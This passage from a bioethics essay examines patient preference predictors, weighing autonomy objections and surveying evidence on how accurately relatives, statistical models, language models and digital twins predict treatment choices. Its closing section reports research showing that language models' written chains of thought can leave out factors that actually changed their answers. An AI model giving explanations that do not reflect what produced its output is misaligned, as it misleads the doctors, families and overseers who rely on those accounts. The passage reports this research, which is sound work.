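John does not rule out hospitals using such predictors. He accepts that giving patients what they would prefer is part of respecting their autonomy, so a hospital may have to give up some of one kind of respect to get more of another. He says he might prefer a birthday present his son chose by trying to think as he does to one his son chose by asking Alexa, even if Alexa would be more likely to get it right. But this comparison brings in what Scanlon called the demonstrative value of a choice, since a father wants his son to have thought about him. A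 son who chose slippers after reflecting on his father's age would also have thought about him, so the example does not show that the categories themselves matter.

A weaker requirement, which Earp and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Collin O'Neil, is easier to defend. Under this requirement, a prediction should use information that the person would consider appropriately related to how her preferences developed, or at least would not reject as inappropriate. Jane might never cite her age as a reason for refusing a ventilator but still agree that growing old had changed what she wanted. She might not accept a prediction based on her race. This version allows predictions based on the many facts that we recognise as having shaped us but don't treat as reasons.

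### Evidence and reasons

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler concede that John's criticism would be compelling if the predictor were supposed to reason as the patient would have, or to find the best reasons for a treatment. But they think it does neither. If doctors use the fact that a patient was born in Ohio to predict her choice, they treat it as evidence that she would refuse aggressive treatment, without claiming that it is a reason to refuse.

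John could accept this and still insist that doctors should use only evidence the patient would endorse. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler therefore argue further that a surrogate's reasons for a choice have no bearing on the patient's autonomy. If autonomy means making one's own decisions, a patient who can't decide has none for the predictor to violate. Autonomy might also mean living by one's own preferences and values, which doctors can still help or hinder. But autonomy in this sense covers only the patient's own life, and we can care about things outside it. In an example from Derek Parfit, a traveller meets a stranger on a train and strongly wants her to succeed, though they will never meet again. Someone who later helped the stranger would not be respecting the traveller's autonomy. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler hold that a person's life consists of what she does and what happens to her,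 which includes being given a breathing tube but not her surrogate's reasons for choosing it.

They apply this to a patient called Tilquin, who is unconscious after a car crash. She was not proud of her birthplace and did not want anyone to consider it when deciding for her. If her surrogate, Suarez, tells the technician where she was born, the prediction has a 75% chance of matching what she would want. Without it, the chance is 55%. Suarez has a real dilemma. On their account, telling the technician better respects Tilquin's autonomy, while keeping quiet respects her wishes about how he decides, which is not a matter of autonomy. They concede that such wishes matter, and that a very strong one can outweigh a better chance of the right treatment. They also concede that a patient's opposition to the predictor is a reason not to use it, but they deny that this reason comes from the patient's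 autonomy.

Autonomy seems to cover what others may consider when they decide for a patient. Suppose Tilquin had named Suarez as her surrogate and barred her brother from having any say. Doctors would follow both instructions out of respect for her autonomy, although neither mentions a treatment. If she also instructed Suarez to ignore her birthplace, that would be one more decision about how others may act for her. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler need to explain why autonomy covers who decides but not what that person may consider. If they say it covers neither, they must give up the usual explanation of why a chosen surrogate has authority.

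Other people's reasons also seem to be part of what happens to us. Suppose a man marries a woman for her money but treats her exactly as a loving husband would until she dies. She never finds out, but most of us would think her marriage was not what she believed, and that this matters to how her life went. The doctor who withheld ventilators out of contempt is a similar case. But neither example counts against Suarez or doctors who use a predictor, who are trying to do what the patient would want. The examples show that a surrogate's reasons can matter to a patient's autonomy, but not that a surrogate who uses her birthplace as evidence is acting for a bad reason.

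Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler also imagine a game show in which your spouse has to guess your treatment preferences in a series of medical cases, and you win a million dollars if every guess is right. They think nearly everyone would want their spouse to use the most accurate method, even if it relied on facts that the person whose preferences are being guessed would not treat as reasons. That is surely true, but the prize depends only on whether the guesses are right. Someone could want her husband to use any method that wins the money and still care how he decides whether she lives.

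The disagreement about autonomy continued over the personalised predictor, or P4, which would draw on a patient's own writings and records. Marco Annoni argued that respecting autonomy takes a patient's actual and explicit consent, so nobody can respect the autonomy of a patient who can't give it. If acting on presumed values were enough, he argued, doctors could secretly give a placebo to a competent patient who would probably have wanted one and still be respecting her autonomy. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, defended the P4 in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025). In their view, a competent patient's current choice comes first, and deceiving her undermines it. When she can no longer choose, doctors can still respect the autonomy she used to have by following her directives or, if there are none, her values and preferences. The group also points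 out that Annoni's standard would rule out many accepted practices, such as emergency treatment of unconscious patients. It still defends personalised prediction in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

This is a good answer to Annoni. It resembles Enoch's distinction between having the last word, which an unconscious patient can no longer do, and living by one's commitments, which others can still help her do. But Earp and colleagues agree with Annoni that respect for autonomy is more than satisfying preferences, and say they know of nobody who seriously argues otherwise. That makes it harder to defend a predictor that uses only age, sex and diagnosis, because it estimates what a patient would choose without showing whether that choice reflects anything she values.

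### Preferences about the method

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, accepts most of what Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler say but raises an objection they do not discuss. A higher-order preference is a preference about one's preferences, or about how one's choices are made. Mainz's objection has four steps:

1. Respecting a patient's autonomy involves respecting her preferences about how others decide for her, as well as her preferences about treatment.
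2. Without evidence about which she cares about more, nobody has a principled reason to put her treatment preferences first.
3. Some patients would not want anyone to use a predictor for them.
4. Therefore, using a predictor by default may violate a patient's autonomy as much as ignoring which treatment she would want.

Mainz gives the example of Adam, who has a severe brain haemorrhage. Adam hasn't spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say in his treatment. He would want to come off life support but has never told anyone. His mother guesses this correctly, while the rest of the family thinks he would want to stay on it. If the doctors exclude his mother, as he would wish, they will follow the others and keep him alive against his preference. Mainz thinks letting her have a say would be worse.

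The case shows that people can care about who decides as well as about the result. But it is incomplete as an objection to the predictor. If the predictor correctly estimated Adam's choice, doctors would take him off life support without involving his mother, and he would get both things he wanted. Mainz needs a case in which the patient objects to the predictor itself.

In a survey that Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler cite, 15% of respondents did not want anyone to use a predictor for them, even if it helped surrogates guess more accurately. Another 54% wanted their families to receive the prediction, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 7% wanted doctors to follow it regardless. Most respondents would therefore accept a predictor, but only a quarter wanted doctors to follow it by default. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler count the overall support as a reason to use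 the predictor, along with evidence that most patients care more about getting the right treatment than about how it is chosen. Mainz replies that finding out whether a patient would object to the predictor may matter as much as finding out which treatment she would want.

Mainz notices that this could start a regress. The best way to predict whether Adam would accept a predictor might be to use another predictor, and he might have views about that too. But few people have preferences that far removed from their treatment, and a hospital can usually stop the regress by asking the patient. A nurse who asks new patients whom to call in an emergency could also ask whether they would want their doctors to use a predictor. Ana and Ben arrived unconscious, so nobody could ask them. For such patients, Mainz recommends keeping the predictor but looking for better ways to account for what they would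 think of it. He adds that his objection applies to any attempt to predict a patient's preferences, including a relative's. Doctors could avoid it by considering only the patient's best interests, but then they would ignore her preferences.

Mainz suggests that John's objection is a special case of his own. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024), a review of the debate, similarly treats the complaint that someone decided for reasons the patient does not endorse as a matter of higher-order autonomy. But Mainz's objection applies only if doctors violate a patient's preference about how they predict her choices. Jane may have no such preference, because she may never have wondered whether doctors should use her age to predict what she would choose. John's objection depends on how she understands herself, and applies even if she has never heard of a predictor.

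### Trusting someone to decide

Patients who have a wish about how decisions are made for them probably most often want a relative to decide. In 2014 the psychiatrist and bioethicist Scott Kim argued that the predictor's supporters put too much weight on accuracy, because many people, perhaps most, express their autonomy as much by trusting relatives to use their judgement as by trying to control future decisions. Accuracy only measures how often a decision matches what the patient would have chosen, so a more accurate method could respect these people less. Kim added that a sizable minority may have no preferences to predict, and that changes in people's own answers over time limit how precisely anyone can validate a predictor.

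Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply that most patients who want their families involved say it is because their families know what they want. Only about 22% give priority to involving their families when the families do not know. They add that a hospital can show relatives the prediction and leave the decision to them. Showing relatives the prediction answers Kim well as long as they really do decide. The survey evidence is less convincing, since more than a fifth of patients is not a negligible group. People may also trust a relative's judgement about situations they themselves have never considered. A woman who says that her husband "will know what to do" may have no preference for him to report, and may want him to work out what would suit her.

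Um (2022), in *Autonomy, shared agency and prediction*, describes naming a surrogate as entrusting someone with important decisions about one's life. On this view, following a chosen surrogate respects the patient's autonomy in a way that following a predictor cannot, because the patient's agency is part of the decision. This argument does not apply to Ana or Ben, who did not choose a surrogate. Um also argues that trying to predict someone's hypothetical choice can itself be disrespectful. The clearest case is a patient who could answer if asked.

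Surrogates seem to welcome predictors that leave them in charge. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for patients, and 21 supported the idea. The other five said they would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. John, Kim and Um would not all welcome that result. A surrogate acts as Um describes if she sets a prediction aside to do what her mother trusted her to do, but not if she simply prefers her own opinion.

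*Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor* accepts Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler's argument that systematic use of predictors need not cause widespread violations of autonomy. But it argues that particular uses could threaten autonomy, so hospitals would need restrictions and safeguards. This fits the objections above, which are strongest against a predictor that overrules a patient's directive, chosen surrogate or known refusal to have their choices predicted, and much weaker when the patient has left none of these.

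### "She would choose this"

Ana has left none of them. Suppose her doctors withhold the ventilator and explain that she would choose this, having used her age and sex only as evidence of what she would choose. Their reason then seems to be what she would choose rather than her age or sex, and the question is whether she would accept that reason.

There is a good case that Ana would accept it. We do not usually ask people to endorse the evidence about them. If Ana's sister remembered her saying that she would never want to live on a machine, the doctors could act on that memory, although it would be absurd for Ana herself to refuse a ventilator because her sister remembered something. The survey is evidence in the same way. People also often accept that they would choose something as a reason to give it to them, as Sharadin's host would once he had explained the wine. Enoch argues that doctors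 have the same reason to withhold blood whichever faith leads a patient to refuse it. If so, they may be able to respect a commitment without knowing what it is. If Ana's faith would have led her to refuse, doctors who act on her predicted refusal do what her faith requires without knowing about it.

However, "she would choose this" is only the result of Ana's reasoning. If she were awake, she would not give it as her reason for refusing. Whether she would accept it as a reason for someone else's decision depends on why she would refuse, which the prediction leaves out. The doctors got the same prediction for Ben, but he would not accept his refusal as a reason for letting him die once he knew who pays the bills. So the doctors cannot tell which of the two would endorse their reason.

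The doctors also claim more than they know when they say that Ana would refuse the ventilator. They know that most people like her would refuse, and infer that she probably would too. Ana might accept a 95% chance that she would refuse as a sufficient reason to let her die, but not a 60% chance. If she is one of the few who would want the ventilator, the doctors' reason is false.

Some evidence can also bring in reasons that patients would reject. Rid and Wendler's list of characteristics includes income and health insurance. Suppose many poorer respondents say they would refuse long-term ventilation because they expect their families to pay for it, as Ben did. The model would then predict refusal for other poor patients, and doctors could withhold treatment from them without anyone mentioning money. Telling respondents who pays would help, because the predictions would come closer to what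 Harsanyi called informed preferences. But Rid and Wendler's scenarios cover burdens, outcomes, probabilities and durations, and leave out costs. Even accurate information would not fix the problem if the bills were real and the respondents had got used to going without. Some surrogates in the interview study worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minority groups.

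The objection about hidden reasons applies to relatives too. A sister who remembers only that Ana refused a ventilator may not know why. But she can often say more when the doctors ask, and she may notice if Ana refused for a bad reason. A predictor that used religion and attitudes to death would come closer to Ana's reasons than one that used only age and sex, if someone could supply the information. It would still not show that her faith, rather than something that often goes with it, would have led her to refuse.

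Makins (2024), in *Algorithms Advise, Humans Decide*, argues that much of the philosophical disagreement about predictors comes from overlooking the difference between an algorithm's prediction and the decision someone makes with it. The distinction matters here because only the decision is made for reasons that Ana could accept or reject. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler are right that the model treats her age as evidence, but whether she would endorse what her doctors do with the result depends partly on what else they tried to find out.

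Suppose they looked for anyone who knew Ana and found nobody, they could not tell which treatment was better, and the prediction was strong. They could honestly tell her that they wanted to do what she would have chosen, and that the choices of people like her were the only guide they had. She might well accept that as a good reason, even though it leaves out her faith. She would have much less cause to accept it if her sister had been in the corridor and nobody had asked her.

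## How often do relatives and predictive models get a person's choice right?

Ana would have more reason to accept a decision based on what similar people choose if such predictions are usually right and her sister could not do better. Nobody can check with Ana herself whether a prediction is right. Earp and colleagues list the obstacles: a patient may have left no record of what she wanted, nobody can ask her afterwards if she dies, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed her views. Researchers therefore ask people who can still choose what treatment they would want if they had a particular illness, then test whether a relative or a program can guess their answers.

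### Relatives

In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed the 16 studies in English that had used this method with relatives and other surrogates. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, over 90% of which involved treatment to save or sustain life. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, and she is unlikely to wake. The surrogate has to predict whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped. Surrogates were right in about 68% of the 19,526 paired answers.

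In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the same three researchers reported from the review that surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would appoint. Discussing treatment preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy either, and several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates.

Some evidence on discussion is more positive. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%, and includes two small studies from the 1990s in which talking seemed to help. In one, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher guessed better than those who did not. But *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older adults and their partners, gives much the same account of the wider evidence as the 2006 review. It suggests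 that these conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, some families become more confident but no more accurate. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that only 35% of surrogates of African-American dialysis patients agreed with the patient about the goals of care, and that surrogates' confidence had little to do with whether they agreed.

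All these figures show how well relatives guess a patient's choice when researchers ask them to. In hospital, many surrogates focus more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. The life-story article also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, did so. Stress and grief may also make a relative's judgement worse at the bedside than in an interview, so accuracy in real decisions may be lower than 68%.

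In 2007, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a first version of their population-based indicator, a single rule based on national surveys. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if the treatment offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule used no other information about the patient, such as age, sex or religion. It matched patients' choices 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios. The researchers suspect that both scores were above 68% because these scenarios were easier, with familiar conditions such as coma.

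So relatives who had known the patient for years were no more accurate than a rule that used no information about her. But the relatives and the rule may have been right about different patients, and average accuracy does not show which ones.

### If 70% refuse

Suppose 70 of every 100 patients in Ana's condition would refuse long-term ventilation and 30 would want it. A program that always predicts refusal is right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the surrogates in the 2006 review, but it is wrong about all 30 who want the ventilator. Now suppose relatives are right about 68% of the patients in each group.

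| Patients out of 100 | Program that always predicts refusal | Relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Would refuse, and prediction is right | 70 of 70 | 48 of 70 |
| Would want it, and prediction is right | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All correct predictions | 70 | 68 |

The relatives save 20 people whom the program would have let die against their wishes, but they also put 22 people who would have refused ventilators on them. Anyone who thinks, like the U.S. Supreme Court in *Cruzan*, that wrongly continuing treatment is easier to correct than wrongly stopping it should prefer the relatives, despite their lower score.

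Researchers often deal with this problem by reporting a statistic called kappa. If A is the observed rate of agreement and E is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side says yes and no, then kappa is (A − E) / (1 − E). For the program, A and E are both 70%, so its kappa is zero. For the relatives, A is 68% and E is about 53%, so their kappa is about 0.32.

Real relatives can do much worse than these invented ones. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* presented stroke scenarios to 200 pairs of patients and surrogates, who agreed 76.5% of the time overall. When the choice was between the clot-dissolving drug tPA and no treatment, they agreed 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. In another scenario, they identified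 two of the 19 patients who preferred a procedure to remove the clot. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the four scenarios, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The 70% figure is close to the share of older Americans who say they would reject life-prolonging treatment. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization*, analysed the answers of 5,373 people to two scenarios. In one they would be in constant, severe pain but with their minds intact, and in the other free of pain but unable to speak, walk or recognise anyone. Sixty-nine percent would reject treatment in both. From the other answers, we can calculate that always predicting refusal would be right for about 74% of people in the pain scenario and 85% in the disability scenario.

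A hospital that followed the majority's choice would let some patients die who wanted to live, and those patients would disproportionately be Black or poor. Nearly 19% of those who would accept treatment in both scenarios were Black, compared with 6% of those who would reject it in both. About 28% of the first group were on both Medicare and Medicaid, a combination that mostly covers older people with low incomes, compared with 11% of the second. Rid and Wendler's fuller predictor could find some of these patients because it would use race and income. That makes it harder to justify leaving out race merely because some patients would not accept a prediction based on it.

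### Patients who change their answers

Patients' own answers also change over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, which found that most people's end-of-life preferences were stable, though about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, found less stability when they reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. The researchers argue that earlier reviews found stability because those reviews relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

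Among the better studies in the new review, the share of patients who changed their answers was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. This is partly because patients who are asked more often have more chances to change an answer. Murali and colleagues also counted changes in where patients wanted to die, and used the highest figure when a study gave several, so their result does not mean that half of seriously ill patients would reverse a decision about a ventilator.

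The reasons patients change their preferences also matter. The review links changes to hospital stays, hopelessness and misunderstandings about the illness. In one study, patients who were wrong about their prognosis were more likely to shift towards wanting aggressive treatment. Someone who correctly predicted their new preference might only be predicting the effect of a mistake, as with Ben.

Instability in people's answers limits how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose Ana has a settled view about ventilators, but on any given day there is a small chance that she gives the opposite answer. If she gives her settled answer with probability q, two of her answers will match with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they match 80% of the time, q is about 0.89. Even a predictor that always gave her settled answer would then match a single answer of hers only about 89% of the time. That is still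 better than relying on her answer from last month, which would match 80% of the time.

This calculation treats each changed answer as a mistake. If Ana has really changed her mind, her doctors should follow the new answer, and a program that learned from her old letters will be wrong until it has newer evidence.

### Programs that predict treatment choices

Researchers have begun to build predictors of the kind Rid and Wendler proposed. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first one to use machine learning. Its developers, two of whom are critics of the personalised predictor, took data on 1,811 people in Switzerland from a European survey of ageing and tried to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information hospitals are likely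 to have on file, and a third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's choices more accurately than their partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

In the 2019/2020 round of the same Swiss survey, 65.2% of respondents wanted CPR, according to *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*. The two samples are not identical, but always guessing yes would probably be right about 65% of the time, so using personal data made the best model only five or six percentage points more accurate than that.

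In the same analysis, only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside a hospital in Switzerland is very unlikely to survive until discharge. Those who knew this were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjustment for social, regional and health differences. Many of the choices that the model learned to predict may therefore depend on an overestimate of the chance of survival, and a more accurate model would reproduce that error more faithfully. Rid and Wendler's plan to inform respondents before surveying them would help, but researchers would have to collect new data rather than reuse an existing survey.

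In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, now several generations old, on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy. Its accuracy was 64% after ten examples and 53%, barely better than chance, after five. A follow-up on kidney transplants, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, attributes the 70% to data in which patients' preferences were much alike. If so, the score is weak evidence that GPT-4 could tell one patient from another.

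A person's past choices can contain more information than a language model extracts from them. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of how a person would allocate scarce kidneys. The examples hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also decline to decide. These choices concern strangers' treatment and, unlike a patient's emails, all have the same simple format, which suits a small network.

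The National University of Singapore's medical school is developing a personalised predictor. The school's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. That is well above the figures for relatives, but it would be less impressive if most participants had made similar choices, as the patients in the stroke study did.

### Simulations of individuals

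The largest tests of whether personal information improves predictions come from outside medicine. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer speak to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life story and views on society. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, as that person would.

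A revised version of the study used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model gave the same answer as the person 69.4% of the time when it had the interview, and 72.8% when it also had the person's other survey answers. The second figure is about twelve points higher than the 60.4% it scored with only demographic facts, which was about the same as giving everyone the most common answer (59.3%). Participants who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

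This supports the claim that a predictor with information about Ana's life would do better than one with only her age, sex and diagnosis. But the gain disappeared when participants played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 when guessing that everyone would act like the average participant. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values affect their behaviour when something is at stake. A decision about a ventilator has far more at stake than a game, so good predictions of survey answers are weak evidence that a model could predict that decision.

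The two-week retest also explains some of the higher figures in this field. An earlier version of the study reported 85%, which Earp and colleagues cite as the model's accuracy, but that figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, a score of 1.0 on this scale means that the simulation predicts people's answers as well as their own answers two weeks later do. Because participants are not perfectly consistent, the score is always higher than the raw accuracy. In the revised study, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on this scale (59.3 divided by 79.5) without using any information about the individual.

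Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions so that other researchers could build and test such simulations, often called digital twins. The first twins scored 72%, or 88% as a ratio. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins'. The studies covered 164 outcomes on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation.

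The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. On average the twins scored 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and a model with only demographic facts scored 0.746. Giving the twins hundreds of the person's other answers made no significant difference to accuracy.

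Adding the other data to demographics did raise the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, from 0.145 to about 0.20. This correlation measures how well the twins capture who scores higher than whom. Peng and colleagues show how it can rise without the predictions getting any closer, using two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If the model predicts 3 for both, it is off by one each time. If it predicts 3 and 5, it is still off by one each time, but it now ranks the two people correctly. Getting the order right may be enough for market research, but a doctor needs to know whether a particular patient would refuse, not just whether she is more likely to refuse than another patient.

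The two teams got different results partly because they tried to predict different things. Park and colleagues predicted attitudes that interviews and surveys are good at revealing, though they removed questions that overlapped with what the model had seen. Peng and colleagues tested their twins on new experiments that often had little to do with the earlier questions. They also tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which did no better overall, but they did not test the model Park and colleagues used. Few people have discussed long-term ventilation in their emails or in an interview about their lives, so predicting Ana's choice would often be closer to the twins' harder task.

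One error the twins tended to make was showing perfect knowledge on factual questions that the real people got wrong. A twin of Ben might answer as if he knew that his children would owe nothing, and so accept or refuse the ventilator for reasons he had never considered. If the twin predicted acceptance and Ben refused, a study would count the prediction as an error, although it might be closer to what Harsanyi called his informed preference.

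### What patients and relatives want

People may care about more than accuracy. *A new method for making treatment decisions for incapacitated patients* (2016), by Wendler, Wesley and colleagues, was the first study of whether patients support a preference predictor. It surveyed 1,169 patients at a specialist hospital, with a response rate of about 60%. Patients strongly supported the idea, though most would leave the decision with their families. Most of the surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* also supported it, but several would not use a predictor even if it made their guesses more accurate.

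This disagreement is serious because a patient who wants her family to have the prediction may be counting on them to use it. Both studies were about statistical predictors, and people may require greater accuracy from a language model that uses their private messages. Earp and colleagues have announced findings on how accurate such a system would have to be for patients and relatives to use it.

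Accurate predictions also help patients only if doctors act on them. Skolarus and colleagues found no association between people's stated preferences and whether they received life-prolonging treatment in their last year of life. This may be partly because answers to imaginary scenarios are a poor guide to real choices. But even the preferences that seriously ill patients express often don't match the orders in their medical records. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the two agreed only 30.2% of the time.

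### Right answers and reasons

These studies count how often a prediction matches the patient's choice, which cannot distinguish someone who understands the patient from someone who guesses the right answer for the wrong reason. A program that predicted refusal for both Ana and Ben would have scored two out of two. A sister who predicted refusal because she thought Ana only feared the tube would also have been marked correct, as would a son who predicted it without knowing that Ben was worried about the bills.

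Relatives seem to find reasons hard to predict too. The life-story article describes a test of whether surrogates could predict the story a patient would tell about her life, not just her treatment choice, and concludes that their accuracy was inadequate. This weakens the assumption that relatives' understanding of a patient makes up for their inaccuracy in predicting her choices. Ana's sister may know about her faith, but another patient's sister may misunderstand her and still guess her choice correctly.

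Asking patients about their values does not necessarily reveal what they would choose. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, 810 patients at family practices in Canada rated how much various considerations mattered. The median rating was 10 out of 10 for being comfortable, for having more time with family and for not having death prolonged. A few more months on a ventilator might give a patient time with her family while prolonging her death, so a patient who rated both considerations at 10 has not said whether she would accept the ventilator. If she refused it, her refusal would not show which considerations led to her decision.

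Researchers could test for reasons more directly by asking people why they chose what they did, correcting any factual mistakes, and asking again. They could then tell people the basis on which a relative or a program had decided and ask whether they accept it.

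## Can a model trained on a person's own words decide for that person's reasons?

If doctors rely on a statistical predictor, the only reason they can give Ana for their decision is that people like her usually refuse. Earp and colleagues proposed the P4 partly to give patients a better reason. They argue that because the program would learn from what a patient had written and chosen, its predictions would reflect her reasons and values more directly than group statistics do.

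### How the P4 would work

Earp and colleagues begin with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her artificially. A predictor that uses survey data might show that most women like her would refuse. The P4 is meant to detect whether S is an exception.

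Its developers would first collect text by or about S. The simplest version would use her emails, her blog and social media posts, the treatment decisions in her medical records and, with permission, transcripts of conversations with her doctors. A fuller version would add her answers to questions about imagined illnesses, or her choices in a phone game that made her trade one consideration against another. If she had done none of this, people close to her could answer questions about her after she lost capacity.

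The developers would then fine-tune a large language model on this text. Such a model has already learned, from an enormous amount of writing, to predict the next word or part of a word. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller collection, so that it keeps its general command of language but writes more like S. The developers could give her medical records more influence than her shopping history by repeating the records more often during training.

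Relatives or doctors would then ask the model which treatment S would want. They could also ask how much say she would want her husband to have, and how certain she would be about each preference. Each prediction would ideally come with a measure of confidence, because a language model's answers can be worded just as confidently when the evidence doesn't support them. Earp and colleagues want relatives and doctors to treat the prediction as one piece of evidence and to remain responsible for the decision.

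In April 2026 Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They call the Swiss predictor of CPR choices "P4-like", but its developers describe it in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* as a patient preference predictor. It was trained on survey answers, so its accuracy does not show whether a model can find a patient's reasons in her letters.

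### Does the program need to know why?

Starke and Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, objected that respecting a patient's former autonomy requires understanding the personal reasoning behind her preferences, which a P4 could not do. In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues doubt that such understanding is necessary. Suppose Grandpa would not want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his full mental capacities. It helps his family to know this even if they have no idea why he feels that way.

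Their original article argues that such critics apply a double standard. If a surrogate correctly reports what a patient recently told her, nobody objects that the surrogate may not appreciate the patient's reasons. But in that case the patient has said what she wants, and most people would accept such a statement as a ground for a decision about their own treatment. A P4's prediction of the same choice from years of emails about other things lacks that ground. The comparison therefore supports using a program to find what a patient said more than it supports using one to guess what she would have said.

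Earp and colleagues also make a patient's reasons harder to ignore when they answer another critic, Schwan. Schwan asked whether the P4 should predict the choice a patient would make or the one that best fits her values, and they prefer the second. They think doctors should not withhold an intravenous drug from a patient who lacks capacity if she would have refused it only because of a morbid fear of needles. Enoch reached the same conclusion about his patient who fears needles. But the program or the people using it must then be able to tell whether a refusal comes from fear or conviction.

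Some patients have no reasons they can put into words, and Earp and colleagues are right that neither a relative nor a program should have to invent any. In the same reply, they suggest how a P4 could help when there are reasons to find. It might report that on 6 June 1990 John emailed his friend Jack, whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, to say that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. John's family could then judge how much the email should count.

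### Right choice, right reasons, wrong basis

A P4 that gave reasons could predict the patient's choice, give reasons she would recognise as her own, and make its prediction because of those reasons. A model could do the first two without the third, as Ben's case shows.

Suppose Ben's children give the hospital ten years of his emails. Dozens mention his fear that a long illness would bankrupt the family. In one, written after he visited a neighbour on a ventilator, he says he would hate his children to spend months at a bedside like that. The model predicts that Ben would refuse the ventilator to spare his children months at his bedside. The prediction is correct, and Ben would recognise the reason as his own even after learning who pays, because it has nothing to do with money.

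Suppose that engineers retrain the model without some of the emails to see which ones the prediction depends on. When they train it on all the emails, it gives an 85% chance that Ben would refuse. The figure is 84% when they leave out only the email about the neighbour, and 40% when they leave out only the ones about the bills. So the prediction came mostly from Ben's mistake, but his daughter would find nothing to correct in the explanation because it never mentions money. If the explanation had included the bills, she could have told the doctors that the family would owe nothing, and they would have known not to rely on the prediction.

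The engineers need to compare probabilities because the predicted choice might stay the same even if they removed something the model had relied on. They would also have to remove all the emails on a subject together, because if Ben had made the same point about his neighbour in five emails, removing any one of them might change very little.

Passing this test would show only that the model's prediction depends on what Ben wrote about his children. The model might use the email as evidence of what he would choose without treating his concern for them as a reason. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler would point out that this is enough for a program that only predicts. But whoever decides for Ben still has to treat his concern as a reason.

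### Do models' explanations match what produced their answers?

Language models often write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call these steps faithful if they reflect the process that produced the answer. A common test is to add something to the question that sways the model, then check whether the steps mention it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments in which Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer or changed the order of multiple-choice options. These changes could alter a model's answers without any corresponding change in its stated reasoning.

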